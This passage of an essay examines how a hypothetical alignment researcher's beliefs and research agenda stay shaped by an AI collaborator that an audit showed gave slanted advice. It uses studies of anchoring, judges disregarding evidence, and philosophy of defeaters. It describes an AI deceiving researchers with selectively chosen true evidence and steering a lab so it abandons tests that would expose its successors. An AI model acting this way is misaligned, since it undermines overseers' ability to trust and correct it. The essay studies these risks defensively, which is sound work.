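Hanna's decision to run the tests on larger models first, and leave long tasks for later, is even harder to examine. It was a choice about how to spend her time, and perhaps a sensible one, so no experiment on larger models can show it to be false. It meant that she didn't run experiments on long tasks, so she has no data, failed predictions or notebook entries from them. She could reread everything she has written and confirm every sentence without learning what she missed.

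The evidence she has collected since then also makes the choice look better. At the start, she might have given each line of work a 50% chance of being worthwhile, so the AI's advice decided between them. She then spent nine months on larger models and got genuine, encouraging results. If such results are four times as likely when a line of work is worthwhile as when it isn't, her odds for larger models rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, while long tasks stay at 50% because she hasn't studied them.

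After the audit, Hanna gives the AI's advice no weight. She compares 80% with 50% and carries on with larger models. If she had started with long tasks and had equally good results there, the two numbers would now be reversed. So the AI's effect on what she studies can persist in full, even though she no longer believes anything because the AI said it and has updated correctly on her results. She has also built software for larger models and become known for working on them, which makes her next experiment on them cheaper and easier to fund.

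A deceptive AI could exploit this without saying anything false. Deciding where research effort should go is one of the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. For the warehouse fire, the remedy that worked best was to give readers another cause for it. The equivalent for a research agenda is another agenda, but Hanna would have to think of one using concepts she partly took from the AI.

Even so, a bad agenda need not be permanent. Researchers can choose a line of work based on how much it would teach them as well as its chance of success. Hanna has already learned a good deal about larger models from nine months of results, so she might well learn more from a month spent on long tasks. A research manager who sees this could fund the neglected work without knowing whether the AI's advice was bad.

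Failures can also expose a framing. If a model passes all of Hanna's tests and then misleads its users with true statements, her definition has a visible gap. Another group might define deception by what the listener comes to believe, run its own tests on the same models and find cases that Hanna's tests miss. Scientists often discover the limits of their concepts this way, without needing to know where the concepts came from.

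Hanna already faced such a challenge when someone asked her about selected truths at a conference. Her reply was reasonable, but it let her go on as before, and she never built the separate tests she said were needed. A failure that breaks something is harder to set aside than a question after a talk, though in alignment such a failure may come only after a lab has released the model.

The neglect of long tasks might be noticed sooner, since only one other group would need to test them to find what Hanna missed. But that group would need to have chosen its own agenda. Labs that take advice from similar AI systems could easily neglect the same experiments, much as nearly all the agents in the Anthropic study took the same approach to sycophancy.

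## Whether the findings apply to expert researchers

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers who spent about an hour on invented fires, invented drugs and five-letter anagrams, whereas Hanna is a specialist who spent nine months on her own research. Whether her R should be lower or higher than theirs depends on how well experts can set aside something they have learned, which researchers have tested on estate agents, judges and scientists working in their own fields.

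### Numbers that professionals should ignore

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave 47 estate agents and 54 undergraduates information about a property, including a listing price that the researchers had altered. The agents had nine years of experience on average, according to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*. Requarth writes that the altered prices shifted the agents' valuations as strongly as the students'. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% among agents, meaning that raising the listing price by $10,000 raised their estimates by about $6,700.

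Most of the agents denied that the price influenced them. Interest.co.nz, describing what seems to be the same experiment, reports that 81% of the agents and 63% of the laypeople said the price had no effect on them. On these figures, most of the students also denied the influence, although Requarth says they admitted it.

The agents had a decent reason to pay attention to the listing price, though, since sellers usually know something about the market and nobody had told the agents that the price was false. A number that people believe is random makes a cleaner test. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. Englich gives the details in *Blind or Biased?* (2006). In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years'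 experience read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and that this number was random. In another, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling loaded dice, and 79% of them called it irrelevant to their decision. Both groups gave longer sentences after the higher number.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, reports an effect of 0.71 standard deviations for the judges and prosecutors and 0.80 for the junior lawyers with the dice. Both are close to the 0.8 average across all kinds of people and tasks. But the first experiment had only 39 participants and the second 52, and Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies in this field are more likely to be published if their results are positive.

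Experience seems mostly to make experts more confident. Englich reports that experienced judges in this research programme were as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their judgements. The wider evidence is less clear. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 2,177 legal professionals (some of them law students) and 6,372 laypeople, and found preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes some difference. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which professional negotiators were less anchored than amateurs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

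Expertise may help unusually little with sentencing. Experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to 15 months in prison, so even a judge who knows the law well apparently can't be sure whether four months or six is right. If the researchers had asked for the legal maximum instead, the judges could have looked it up, and the dice would presumably have had no effect. Hanna's 70% detection rate is more like the sentence until she measures it. After that, she can check the figure, much as the judges could have looked up the maximum.

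### Evidence that judges have to disregard

Judges also get regular practice at ignoring information, because they often hear evidence that the law forbids them to use. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested how well they do this by giving short written cases to 265 American judges recruited at five conferences. Some judges got a version with inadmissible information, and others got the same case without it.

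| What the judges had to ignore | What they decided | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's private admission to a lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
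| A plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a search | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The last column includes only judges who had ruled against using the information, except in the settlement and search cases. The information still influenced them in most cases, although the result for the fraud convictions was only marginally significant (p = .075).

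We can estimate R for two of the cases because some judges admitted the evidence. Among those who admitted the tape of the plaintiff talking to his lawyer, 25% ruled for him. The tape therefore kept (29.2 − 55.6)/(25 − 55.6), or about 0.86, of its effect on the judges who excluded it. The same calculation gives about 0.70 for the sexual history. These figures are very approximate because only 12 and 13 judges admitted the evidence in the two cases, and they probably found it more convincing than the others did.

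The last two rows are more encouraging. Knowing that a search turned up drugs and a murder weapon usually makes the search look more justified, but judges who knew this approved it about as often as judges who knew only what the officer knew beforehand. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges have learned to resist hindsight in general, since other studies have found that it sways them and judicial experience made no difference here. They suggest that some judges have a rule of thumb for this situation, such as never accepting an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. A judge with such a rule doesn't have to estimate anything, so knowing the outcome has little opportunity to affect the decision. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest effect. The search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 21% chance of detecting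 one of 10 points.

Judges may not be much better than other people at disregarding inadmissible evidence. Wistrich and colleagues mention one earlier experiment in which such evidence influenced judges and members of the public about equally.

It isn't clear that any of these findings apply to Hanna. The tape in the contract case is almost certainly genuine, and it shows that the plaintiff never asked for what he now claims he was promised. The law requires a judge to ignore this, while Hanna only has to stop trusting advice she has good reason to doubt. Having a reason does seem to help people disregard information. A review quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* found that jurors relied more on inadmissible prosecution evidence when the judge gave no reason for excluding it. But much of what Hanna took from the AI, including her definition of deception,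 still looks true to her, so setting those ideas aside would be roughly like the judge's task.

Several of the judges recognized their limits and wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the contract case, and one drew an extra box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it. Other judges may not know what influenced their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the earlier ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

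That result may not generalize. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, and found no evidence that sympathy for one side affected their decisions. The judges were spread over eight versions of the case, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

### Scientists and new evidence

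Scientists are more like Hanna than judges are, and the evidence about them is more encouraging. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) asked 1,096 psychologists about studies that several laboratories were going to repeat. The psychologists read summaries of the original results, estimated the size of each effect and gave the probability that it was more than trivial (above *d* = 0.1). After seeing the replication results, they answered again.

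The psychologists changed their minds about as much as they had predicted, but less than they should have under a Bayesian model if they trusted the new results. In an invented example, a psychologist starts at 70%, and a failed replication should lower this to 20% under the model. If the psychologist stopped at 35%, (35 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 0.3, of the expected change would be missing. Someone who doubts the replication could reasonably stop there, just as someone could reasonably discount a retraction that is less reliable than the original claim.

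The study found no evidence that psychologists personally invested in an effect revised their beliefs less, or became more critical of replications that threatened their existing beliefs. This is the best evidence against the idea that Hanna will cling to her conclusions because she built a career on them. But lowering a number on a survey doesn't commit a psychologist to anything, while Hanna would have to rewrite a research plan. The psychologists were also responding to replications, which test the claim itself, as Hanna would if she ran her tests in Finnish. The audit gave her no new results of this kind.

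A retraction notice is a little more like the audit. Greitemeyer (2014) reported that people who had read an article linking height to prosocial behaviour still believed in the link to some extent after learning that the article had been retracted. Zwaan (2014) points out that researchers may be more sensitive to retractions than students are, which would make the effect smaller. Zwaan also relays Greitemeyer's point that this link was implausible to begin with, so a retraction might do even less against a finding that sounds right. Both points seem reasonable. Hanna knows what a retraction means, which would weaken the effect, but she took mostly plausible ideas from her AI, which might strengthen it.

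### Experts who work with AI

Requarth, a scientist who writes about AI in research, describes a neuroscientist who asks an AI for feedback on grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". She can probably tell when the AI gets the neuroscience wrong. Requarth argues that spotting a bad suggestion and noticing a change in one's overall sense of a problem are different skills, and that training in a field doesn't necessarily improve the second.

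The evidence that the findings apply to expert researchers is suggestive at best. In one experiment Requarth cites, 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas, and the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they had the software. Six is a small sample, and if the researchers picked them for their scores without the software, those scores may have been high partly by luck, which would explain some of the drop. The experiment also measured performance only while the readers had the software, so it can't show whether any effect would remain after they learned the software was bad.

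Knowing about AI may not help much either. In a 2025 study that Requarth describes, people used ChatGPT on questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. However, answering these questions is different from doing alignment research, and an alignment researcher's knowledge of how models fail goes well beyond what most people would call AI literacy.

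No one seems to have run the study that would come closest to Hanna's case. It would track scientists as they use AI in their own field, then discredit the AI and measure again. Requarth found no study that did the first part, and none of the studies of professionals described here did the second.

### Reasons to expect more or less influence

The studies of professionals give little reason to think that Hanna can escape the influence of a number more easily than a student can. They give somewhat better reason to expect her to revise a claim that somebody has retested. They provide almost no evidence about framings and research priorities, because the researchers never gave a judge or an estate agent a new way of thinking about the job.

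An expert's knowledge should still help her resist a discredited AI's ideas. She can use it to check factual claims and to come up with another explanation when one fails, which is what the readers of the warehouse story needed. It helps less on questions the field hasn't settled, and alignment has many of those.

Hanna also cares about getting it right. The chance to win a free dinner for accuracy didn't help the students who estimated the number of doctors, but a dinner is a much weaker incentive than a career in safety research. Wistrich and colleagues note that stronger motives could push judges either way, because in a real trial a judge has more reason to obey the rules of evidence but also more reason to stop a plaintiff who is plainly lying. Hanna likewise wants to find her errors before a model is released, but she wants her past nine months to have been worth it.

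An expert researcher can spend weeks on a question that a volunteer answers in a minute. Running new experiments in that time should greatly help her reassess an idea shaped by a discredited AI, but the firefighter studies suggest that rereading her own arguments for it may leave her more convinced than before.

Colleagues are probably a researcher's best protection, since they can object to things she no longer notices. Most trial judges decide alone, but Wistrich and colleagues cite some evidence, which they call mixed, that jurors disregard inadmissible evidence better after discussing a case together than they do individually. This protection depends on having colleagues who think differently. If the whole team worked with the same AI, discussion may mainly reassure everyone.

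On the other side, the length of the collaboration worries me more than anything about Hanna herself.

Nine years of experience selling houses is not evidence about the effects of taking advice from one source for nine months. Earlier research found that corrections work less well on claims people have believed for some time, but the periods in those experiments were much shorter than nine months. A long collaboration also gives a researcher many chances to catch the AI misleading her, which could make her more cautious. If the AI was honest wherever she was likely to check, however, the collaboration would make her less cautious.

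The AI's skill at arguing is less of a concern than it may sound. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. That makes an AI about as persuasive as a capable colleague, and expert researchers are used to dealing with capable colleagues. But a colleague doesn't usually help with every draft, and an AI may. Flattery may add to the effect. Requarth cites a 2026 study in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did, and participants trusted the flattering answers more.

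Finally, Hanna's ideas are now in documents as well as in her head. The 70% figure might appear in a test plan, two papers, a colleague's budget and a memo about whether to release a model. After the audit she lowers her own estimate to 55%, but the figure in the documents is still 70%. In the spring she uses the test plan's figure to work out how many samples she needs. A new colleague who never worked with the AI takes the same figure from one of the papers.

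Published work can keep spreading this way for years. A comment on Zwaan's post mentions a partly withdrawn 2005 psychology paper by Fredrickson and Losada. It had already collected 35 citations in 2014, and according to the comment it carried no retraction notice. The volunteers who read about the warehouse fire handed back their booklets and went home, so their R doesn't include any influence of this kind.

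## When an idea from a discredited source should be kept

Some of the ideas Hanna took from the AI are probably right, and keeping them isn't a mistake if she still has good reasons for them. She can't use R to identify the right ones, because R measures only influence. Philosophers have long argued about how a belief's origin bears on whether anyone should hold it.

### Origins and reasons

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging an idea by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. People usually analyze such cases with a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, which is how somebody comes to think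 of an idea, and the context of justification, which is how people show that it is true. A dream or a dishonest AI can play a part in discovery without weakening the justification.

But people often believe a claim because of who made it, and then its origin is part of the justification. So Hanna cannot ignore the audit and ask only what supports each idea now. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives an everyday example of a cause that is also a reason. White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. If he found out that he had misremembered the name, he would commit no fallacy by becoming less sure. Hanna likewise believes the 70% detection rate because the AI told her so, and she has nothing else to support it, so what she learns about the AI affects her evidence for the rate.

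### Undercutting defeaters

In philosophy, a defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two kinds that John Pollock distinguished. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion as it usually does. For example, the fact that a wall looks red is ordinarily a reason to believe that it is red. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall loses that reason, because a white wall would look the same, but they haven't learned that the wall is white. The ground for the belief remains but no longer justifies it, as McGrath explains in *Undercutting Defeat*.

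The audit undercuts Hanna's 70% by showing that the AI's estimate is poor evidence, so she should return to whatever she would have believed without it. If she had instead planted 100 deceptive answers and her tests had caught only 40, she would have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that the true rate is lower.

What Hanna should do about ideas whose source she has forgotten is less obvious. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) discusses Scott Sturgeon's claim that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a belief about what the original belief is based on. Someone who thinks they know the wall's colour from the label on the paint tin has no reason to care about the lamp. If Sturgeon is right, the audit doesn't directly undercut an idea that Hanna misremembers as her own, and she could reasonably keep it even though it came entirely from slanted advice.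 Still, if she knows how often people who have worked with an AI mistake its ideas for their own, she has some reason to doubt even the ideas that feel like hers.

### Harman's defence of keeping beliefs

In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman defended keeping beliefs whose original grounds are gone. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, explains that Harman compared two theories of how people should revise their beliefs. The foundations theory requires people to keep track of their original justifications and abandon any belief that no longer has an adequate one. Harman preferred the coherence theory, under which people should abandon a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

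Harman mainly argues that nobody can do what the foundations theory asks. Most people know that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but few could say where they learned it. If they gave up every belief they couldn't trace to its source, they would lose most of what they know, and trying to remember all the sources would clutter their minds with useless information. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, reports that Harman took the debriefing experiments as evidence that people don't keep track of their reasons and so can't tell when new evidence undermines them.

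Another of Harman's principles supports keeping Hanna's definition of deception in particular. He held that people shouldn't give up a belief they could immediately and rationally reinstate. If Hanna dropped the definition, she could reason her way back to it within hours without mentioning the AI.

Feldman, one critic of this defence, thinks Harman overlooked a middle position, in which people forget their first reason for a belief but acquire another. For example, Feldman couldn't remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. His belief was still justified because he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. But if he believed next Sunday would be sunny, with no forecast and no such general reason to trust himself, the belief would be unjustified even if nothing counted against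 it.

Feldman's position makes sense of much ordinary knowledge, but it doesn't help Hanna much. To keep a belief about her tests on these grounds, she would have to claim that what she has picked up about them over the past nine months is generally right. She learned much of it from the AI, so the audit casts doubt on that claim.

Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that people who keep a belief after a debriefing are irrational even by Harman's standard. Someone has just told them that their reasons are worthless, and Harman's coherence theory treats this positive undermining, unlike merely forgetting the reasons, as grounds for giving up a belief. The argument seems right about Hanna's 70% but is harder to apply to the students who had written their own explanations of why risk-takers make good firefighters, since the debriefing discredited the two cases but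 not the explanations.

Whether people can keep track of their reasons also depends on their tools. Doyle points out that a computer can record reasons a person would forget, and in 1979 he built a program that does this. His "reason maintenance system" keeps a derived belief as long as at least one noncircular argument for it remains, and drops it when the last one is gone. The noncircularity condition matters to Hanna. If she trusts her definition because her experiments came out so cleanly, and trusts the clean results because they fit her definition, the two beliefs can't support each other once her other reasons are gone.

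Peter Gärdenfors, another defender of the coherence theory, argued that keeping records of the justifications for beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom lose those justifications. That may be true in everyday life, but an audit can remove one of the justifications for hundreds of beliefs at once, which would make the records very useful.

Losing evidence also differs from learning that it was never any good. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz defends keeping beliefs that a person's earlier evidence supported, even after that evidence has deteriorated, partly because dropping them would foreseeably make the person's beliefs less accurate. A mathematician who carefully proved a theorem but has forgotten the proof should still believe the theorem. If she learns that the proof had a gap, she should reconsider, even if she remembers every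 line. Hanna's position is closer to the second case.

### Learning why one believes something

The AI also influenced Hanna in ways that gave her no reason to believe anything, for example by mentioning one definition first. Philosophers call these irrelevant influences. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an influence as irrelevant if it has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

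Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by their meaning alone from sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him. But everyone's beliefs have influences like this, and if such influences were always a reason for doubt, we would have to doubt almost everything we believe.

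White thinks any real worry here comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that equally capable people at Harvard reject the distinction, or would if they considered it. Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees, as it would be if a dictator had brainwashed everyone. The same goes for a lab whose researchers all used the same AI.

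Vavova tests her own answer on an invented experiment. Participants watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for ill elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. An email then tells them that half of them saw hidden images in the video that primed them to read the data this way. A participant can't sensibly reply, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe that it does, so I must have been in the lucky half," because that assumes the point in question. The mere possibility of having been primed by hidden images is no reason for doubt, but the participant has learned that the chance is 50%.

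Vavova concludes from cases like this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter demand that people must have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that demand for all of their beliefs at once, since they would have nothing left to reason from.

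By this standard, Hanna can't justify keeping her definition by rereading her arguments for it, because those arguments are also in doubt. She has to look at what the audit shows. The slanted advice about the tests is a good reason to doubt the 70%, but a weaker reason to doubt the definition, which the auditors never examined and which many people would have reached on their own.

Even if Hanna decides that the AI affected her view of deception, she may not know what to change. Vavova says that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them, so under her principle they need to revise only as far as they can. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying and gives the person a reason to investigate further, but doesn't justify giving up the belief.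 Hanna's definition looks like one of these cases.

### How far belief should fall

For a claim that Hanna accepted on the AI's word, a Bayesian calculation shows how much depends on how the AI was untrustworthy. Suppose she would have given the claim a 30% chance of being true (odds of 3 to 7) before the AI endorsed it.

| What the AI was like | Chance of endorsement if true, compared with if false | Hanna's belief after the endorsement |
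| --- | --- | --- |
| It could tell true ideas from false ones fairly well | 4 times as high | 12 to 7, or 63% |
| It endorsed ideas regardless of their truth | The same | 3 to 7, or 30% |
| It favoured false ideas | Half as high | 1.5 to 7, or 18% |

Before the audit, Hanna thought the first row described her AI, so she gave the idea a 63% chance of being true. If she now thinks the second row does, the audit has completely undercut the endorsement and she should return to 30%. She should go below 30% only if the AI was more likely to endorse the idea if it was false than if it was true. The endorsement is then evidence against the idea, and the rational value of R is about −0.37, which someone who measured only R might mistake for an overreaction.

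Hanna's auditors couldn't tell her which row is right. Suppose she considers all three equally likely, and that the three kinds of AI would endorse 80%, 50% and 30% of true ideas and 20%, 50% and 60% of false ones. On average they endorse 53% of true ideas and 43% of false ones, so the endorsement is still slight evidence for the idea, and her belief should rise from 30% to about 35%. These numbers are invented, and with others her belief could end up a little below 30% instead. But if she doesn't know how the AI went wrong, her belief should usually fall somewhere between the values she would reach if she knew which kind of AI it was.

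A researcher can make the AI's character matter much less by getting her own evidence. Suppose she ignores the AI's endorsement and gives the idea a 30% chance of being true. If she then runs an experiment and gets a result that is five times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false, the odds in its favor rise from 3:7 to 15:7, or a probability of 68%.

### Selected evidence

New evidence helps Hanna only if the AI didn't choose which evidence she would see. Suppose laboratories have run 20 independent experiments on tests like hers. Each experiment had a two-thirds chance of a favourable result if such tests work, and a one-third chance if they don't. Hanna begins at 30%, and the AI tells her about six favourable results. Each result is twice as likely if the tests work, so she doubles her odds six times, reaches 192 to 7, and is 96% sure that the tests work.

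But the AI had read about all 20 experiments and would have told her about six favourable ones whenever at least six existed. If the tests work, at least six almost certainly would. If they don't, there is still about a 70% chance that at least six experiments came out well by luck. So hearing about the six should multiply her odds that the tests work by only about 1.4, raising her probability to 38%. All six results are genuine, so looking them up would not reveal a mistake. She went wrong by treating them as a random sample when the AI had picked them for being favourable.

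The same problem affects the arguments Hanna worked out later. She supported her definition with an example from her own experiments, which can seem independent of the AI even if the AI helped her design them. Suppose it did, and the experiments only asked models to state things that were true or false. They could hardly have produced an example of a model misleading someone with selected truths. She would have found a supporting example whether or not the definition leaves out something important, so the example is very weak evidence that it doesn't. If she counts it as a second reason alongside the AI's advice, she is mostly counting that advice twice.

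Her later work can still support an idea, to the extent that it could have counted against it. If a colleague tried hard to find a counterexample to the definition and failed, that would be much better evidence than ten more experiments of the kind the AI suggested. The conference question about selected truths was a good test for the same reason. It came from somebody who was thinking about a case her experiments had left out.

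### A proof and its importance

The support for some results does not depend at all on the AI's character. Suppose Hanna and the AI also proved that if a model stores true and false statements in a certain way, her tests will catch every lie it tells. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step, has accepted the proof, so the audit gives Hanna no reason to doubt the theorem.

The AI's loss of credibility does give Hanna reason to doubt that the theorem matters for safety. Its importance depends on whether real models store statements the way the theorem assumes, and on whether lies in the theorem's sense are the kind of deception people should worry about most. The AI may have suggested the theorem because it was easy to prove, or because it makes the tests look more reliable than they are, and a proof checker can't detect either problem. Hanna also has to read the formal definitions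 herself, because the checker can't confirm that the statement it verified means what she thinks it means.

A lab could therefore keep every theorem that a discredited AI proved and still need to rethink why it wanted those theorems. Most of Hanna's ideas fall somewhere between a theorem and a reason for wanting one. Her claim about lies in other languages, for instance, will no longer depend on the AI's honesty once she has tested it.

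### What it costs to reject everything

A cautious lab might discard everything the AI touched, which is quick and removes mistakes that nobody would have found. But if the AI contributed 100 ideas and 60 were right, the lab loses those 60 to get rid of the other 40, and it may spend months rediscovering some of them. In alignment research, that delay could also make people less safe, since other developers may not wait.

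How sure Hanna needs to be depends on what she uses the idea for. Suppose she is deciding what to try next, and a true idea would save a month while a false one would waste a month. Then an idea is worth trying if it is more likely true than false. Now suppose she is deciding whether a model is safe to release, and relying on a false idea would do 20 times as much harm as relying on a true one would do good. Then she should rely on it only if she is more than 20/21, or about 95%, sure. So she can take the 70% detection rate out of the release memo today and keep it as a guess to test next month. Much of the pressure to reject everything comes from treating these two decisions as one.

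A rule of rejecting whatever the AI favoured would also give a deceptive AI a way to steer the lab. An AI that expects to be caught eventually, and knows that the lab will then abandon every line of work it recommended, could recommend the work it most wants abandoned, such as a test that would expose its successors. The lab would be treating every endorsement as evidence that an idea is false. That is correct only if the AI favoured false ideas, and an AI that knew about the rule could deliberately favour some true ones.

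This plot is rather elaborate, and it seems less likely than an AI that had a habit of giving people good news. The AI would have to prepare for its own exposure, and until then the lab would be doing the useful work that the AI recommended. But the rule has the same weakness even if nobody exploits it, because a lab that always does the opposite of what the AI advised is still letting that advice decide what it does.

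The alternative is to give the AI's endorsement no weight in either direction and treat each idea as if Hanna had found it unsigned on a whiteboard. The AI then can't steer her through its endorsements, but it could still have steered her by choosing which ideas to show her. She can also go back to 30% only if she knows that this is what she would have thought without the AI.

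## Whether the influence can be undone

Hanna may sincerely decide to give the AI's endorsements no weight and still find that its ideas shape her judgement. The table applies Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting mental contamination to the five things she took from the AI.

| What she took | Does she notice? | Does she want to correct it? | Does she know the direction and size? | Can she adjust? |
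| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English results carry over to other languages | Probably | Yes | She can find out by running the tests | Yes |
| The tests catch 70% | Probably | Yes | Probably too high, by an unknown amount | Yes, once she has a better number |
| The definition of deception | She may remember the AI completing her sentence | Only weakly, because it looks right | No, since a definition can't be too high or too low | For one experiment at a time |
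| Larger models first | She may remember the advice, but her results now seem reason enough | Only weakly | Towards larger models, by an unknown amount | Yes, at the cost of months of work |
| Clean separations look promising | Probably not | Not until she notices | No | Hardly, because the impression comes before any deliberate thought |

People are poor at noticing such influences. In the phone book experiment, students who said the ID number had no effect on them still estimated 365 doctors on average, compared with 219 in the control group. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a global survey of forensic examiners, found that most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls the belief in willpower a fallacy and warns that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it.

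Correcting for a bias in the wrong direction makes it worse. Wilson and colleagues told one group of students, falsely, that having a large number in mind would lower their estimates. These students estimated 641 doctors on average, at least 100 more than any group that learned the true direction before comparing the numbers. Students seem to have adjusted their estimates to offset whichever bias the researchers described. Hanna's auditors found that the AI favoured good news about her tests, so she will tend to lower her estimates. If the AI was also too pessimistic about research on long tasks, she would need to judge that research more favourably, but the audit would not prompt her to do so.

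### Correcting too much

Hanna could also overcorrect. Wilson and Brekke's review of early research, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), describes studies in which awareness of an influence removed it, reduced it, reversed it or did nothing. For example, people who have been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder, but those who realized that something arbitrary had made them think about it rated the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

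Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found that people correct for the influence they think is there, which may differ from the actual influence. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1998), Petty, Wegener and White gave 120 Ohio State students a speech in favour of a new final-year exam. The speaker had either praised Ohio State's students or called them less mature than students at the rival University of Michigan. Students liked the proposal more when it came from the speaker who had praised Ohio State's students (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardized scale). When the researchers asked students not to let their opinion of the speaker affect them, the difference reversed slightly (−0.07 against 0.23).

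In a second experiment, with 56 students, some had good reason to read the speech carefully because the exam might affect them. The speaker's manner made almost no difference to these students. But when the researchers asked them to set aside their feelings about the speaker, they rated the proposal higher if the speaker had insulted them, because correcting for a bias they didn't have created a new one. With only about seven students per condition, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

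Hanna could make the same mistake with an estimate that the AI never changed. Suppose she had always thought that her tests wrongly flag 5% of honest answers, and the AI agreed. If she raises this to 10% after the audit to be safe, she introduces an error of her own. R can't measure this error, because the AI's original effect was zero and the formula would divide by it. She could also make the opposite mistake and, in trying to be fair to the AI's ideas, give them more credit than she would give a stranger's.

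Anger can remove the wish to be fair. Partway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State. Students tested after the game reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on them. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may not correct for a very strong dislike, perhaps because it seems justified. A lab that has just discovered that its AI misled it might react the same way.

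### Refuting the claim itself

Refuting a particular claim asks less of Hanna, because she doesn't have to work out how much the AI influenced her. She only has to replace the claim with something better. In the warehouse experiment with the arson story, a bare denial left about 0.92 of the claim's effect, but a denial with another cause left only about 0.23. (These figures use the students who read about the arson and never about the paint as the control group.)

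*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) reviews this and other remedies. Combining an alternative explanation with a warning seems to work best, but no method removes the effect entirely, and in some experiments the alternative didn't help at all. Repeating a retraction helps people who have met the false claim several times, as Hanna has. Some earlier studies found that corrections worked when they came from a trustworthy person, expert or not. But in their own experiment, Buczel and colleagues found that the source mattered only to participants they had first "inoculated" with a warning and counterarguments.

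Suppose Hanna runs her tests in Finnish and finds that they catch 30% of lies, compared with 70% in English. She also discovers that this is because the tests rely partly on English phrases that models tend to use when they lie. She now has a better explanation to use when she thinks about other languages. This remedy suits factual claims and estimates, but somebody has to discover the truth first. Buczel and colleagues note that a credible alternative is often impossible to find outside the laboratory.

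### Why warning the writers didn't work

In Spearing's experiments, refuting specific falsehoods in the misleading AI-written article reduced its influence. But in Williams-Ceci's co-writing experiments, telling people that their AI assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions. The results probably differ because the two kinds of AI text misled people in different ways.

The article contained false statements, so a correction could identify them and give readers the truth. The writing assistant, by contrast, mainly supplied arguments for one side. The debriefing told writers that the selection was slanted but not which arguments were missing, so they had no false statement to reject and no new argument to consider.

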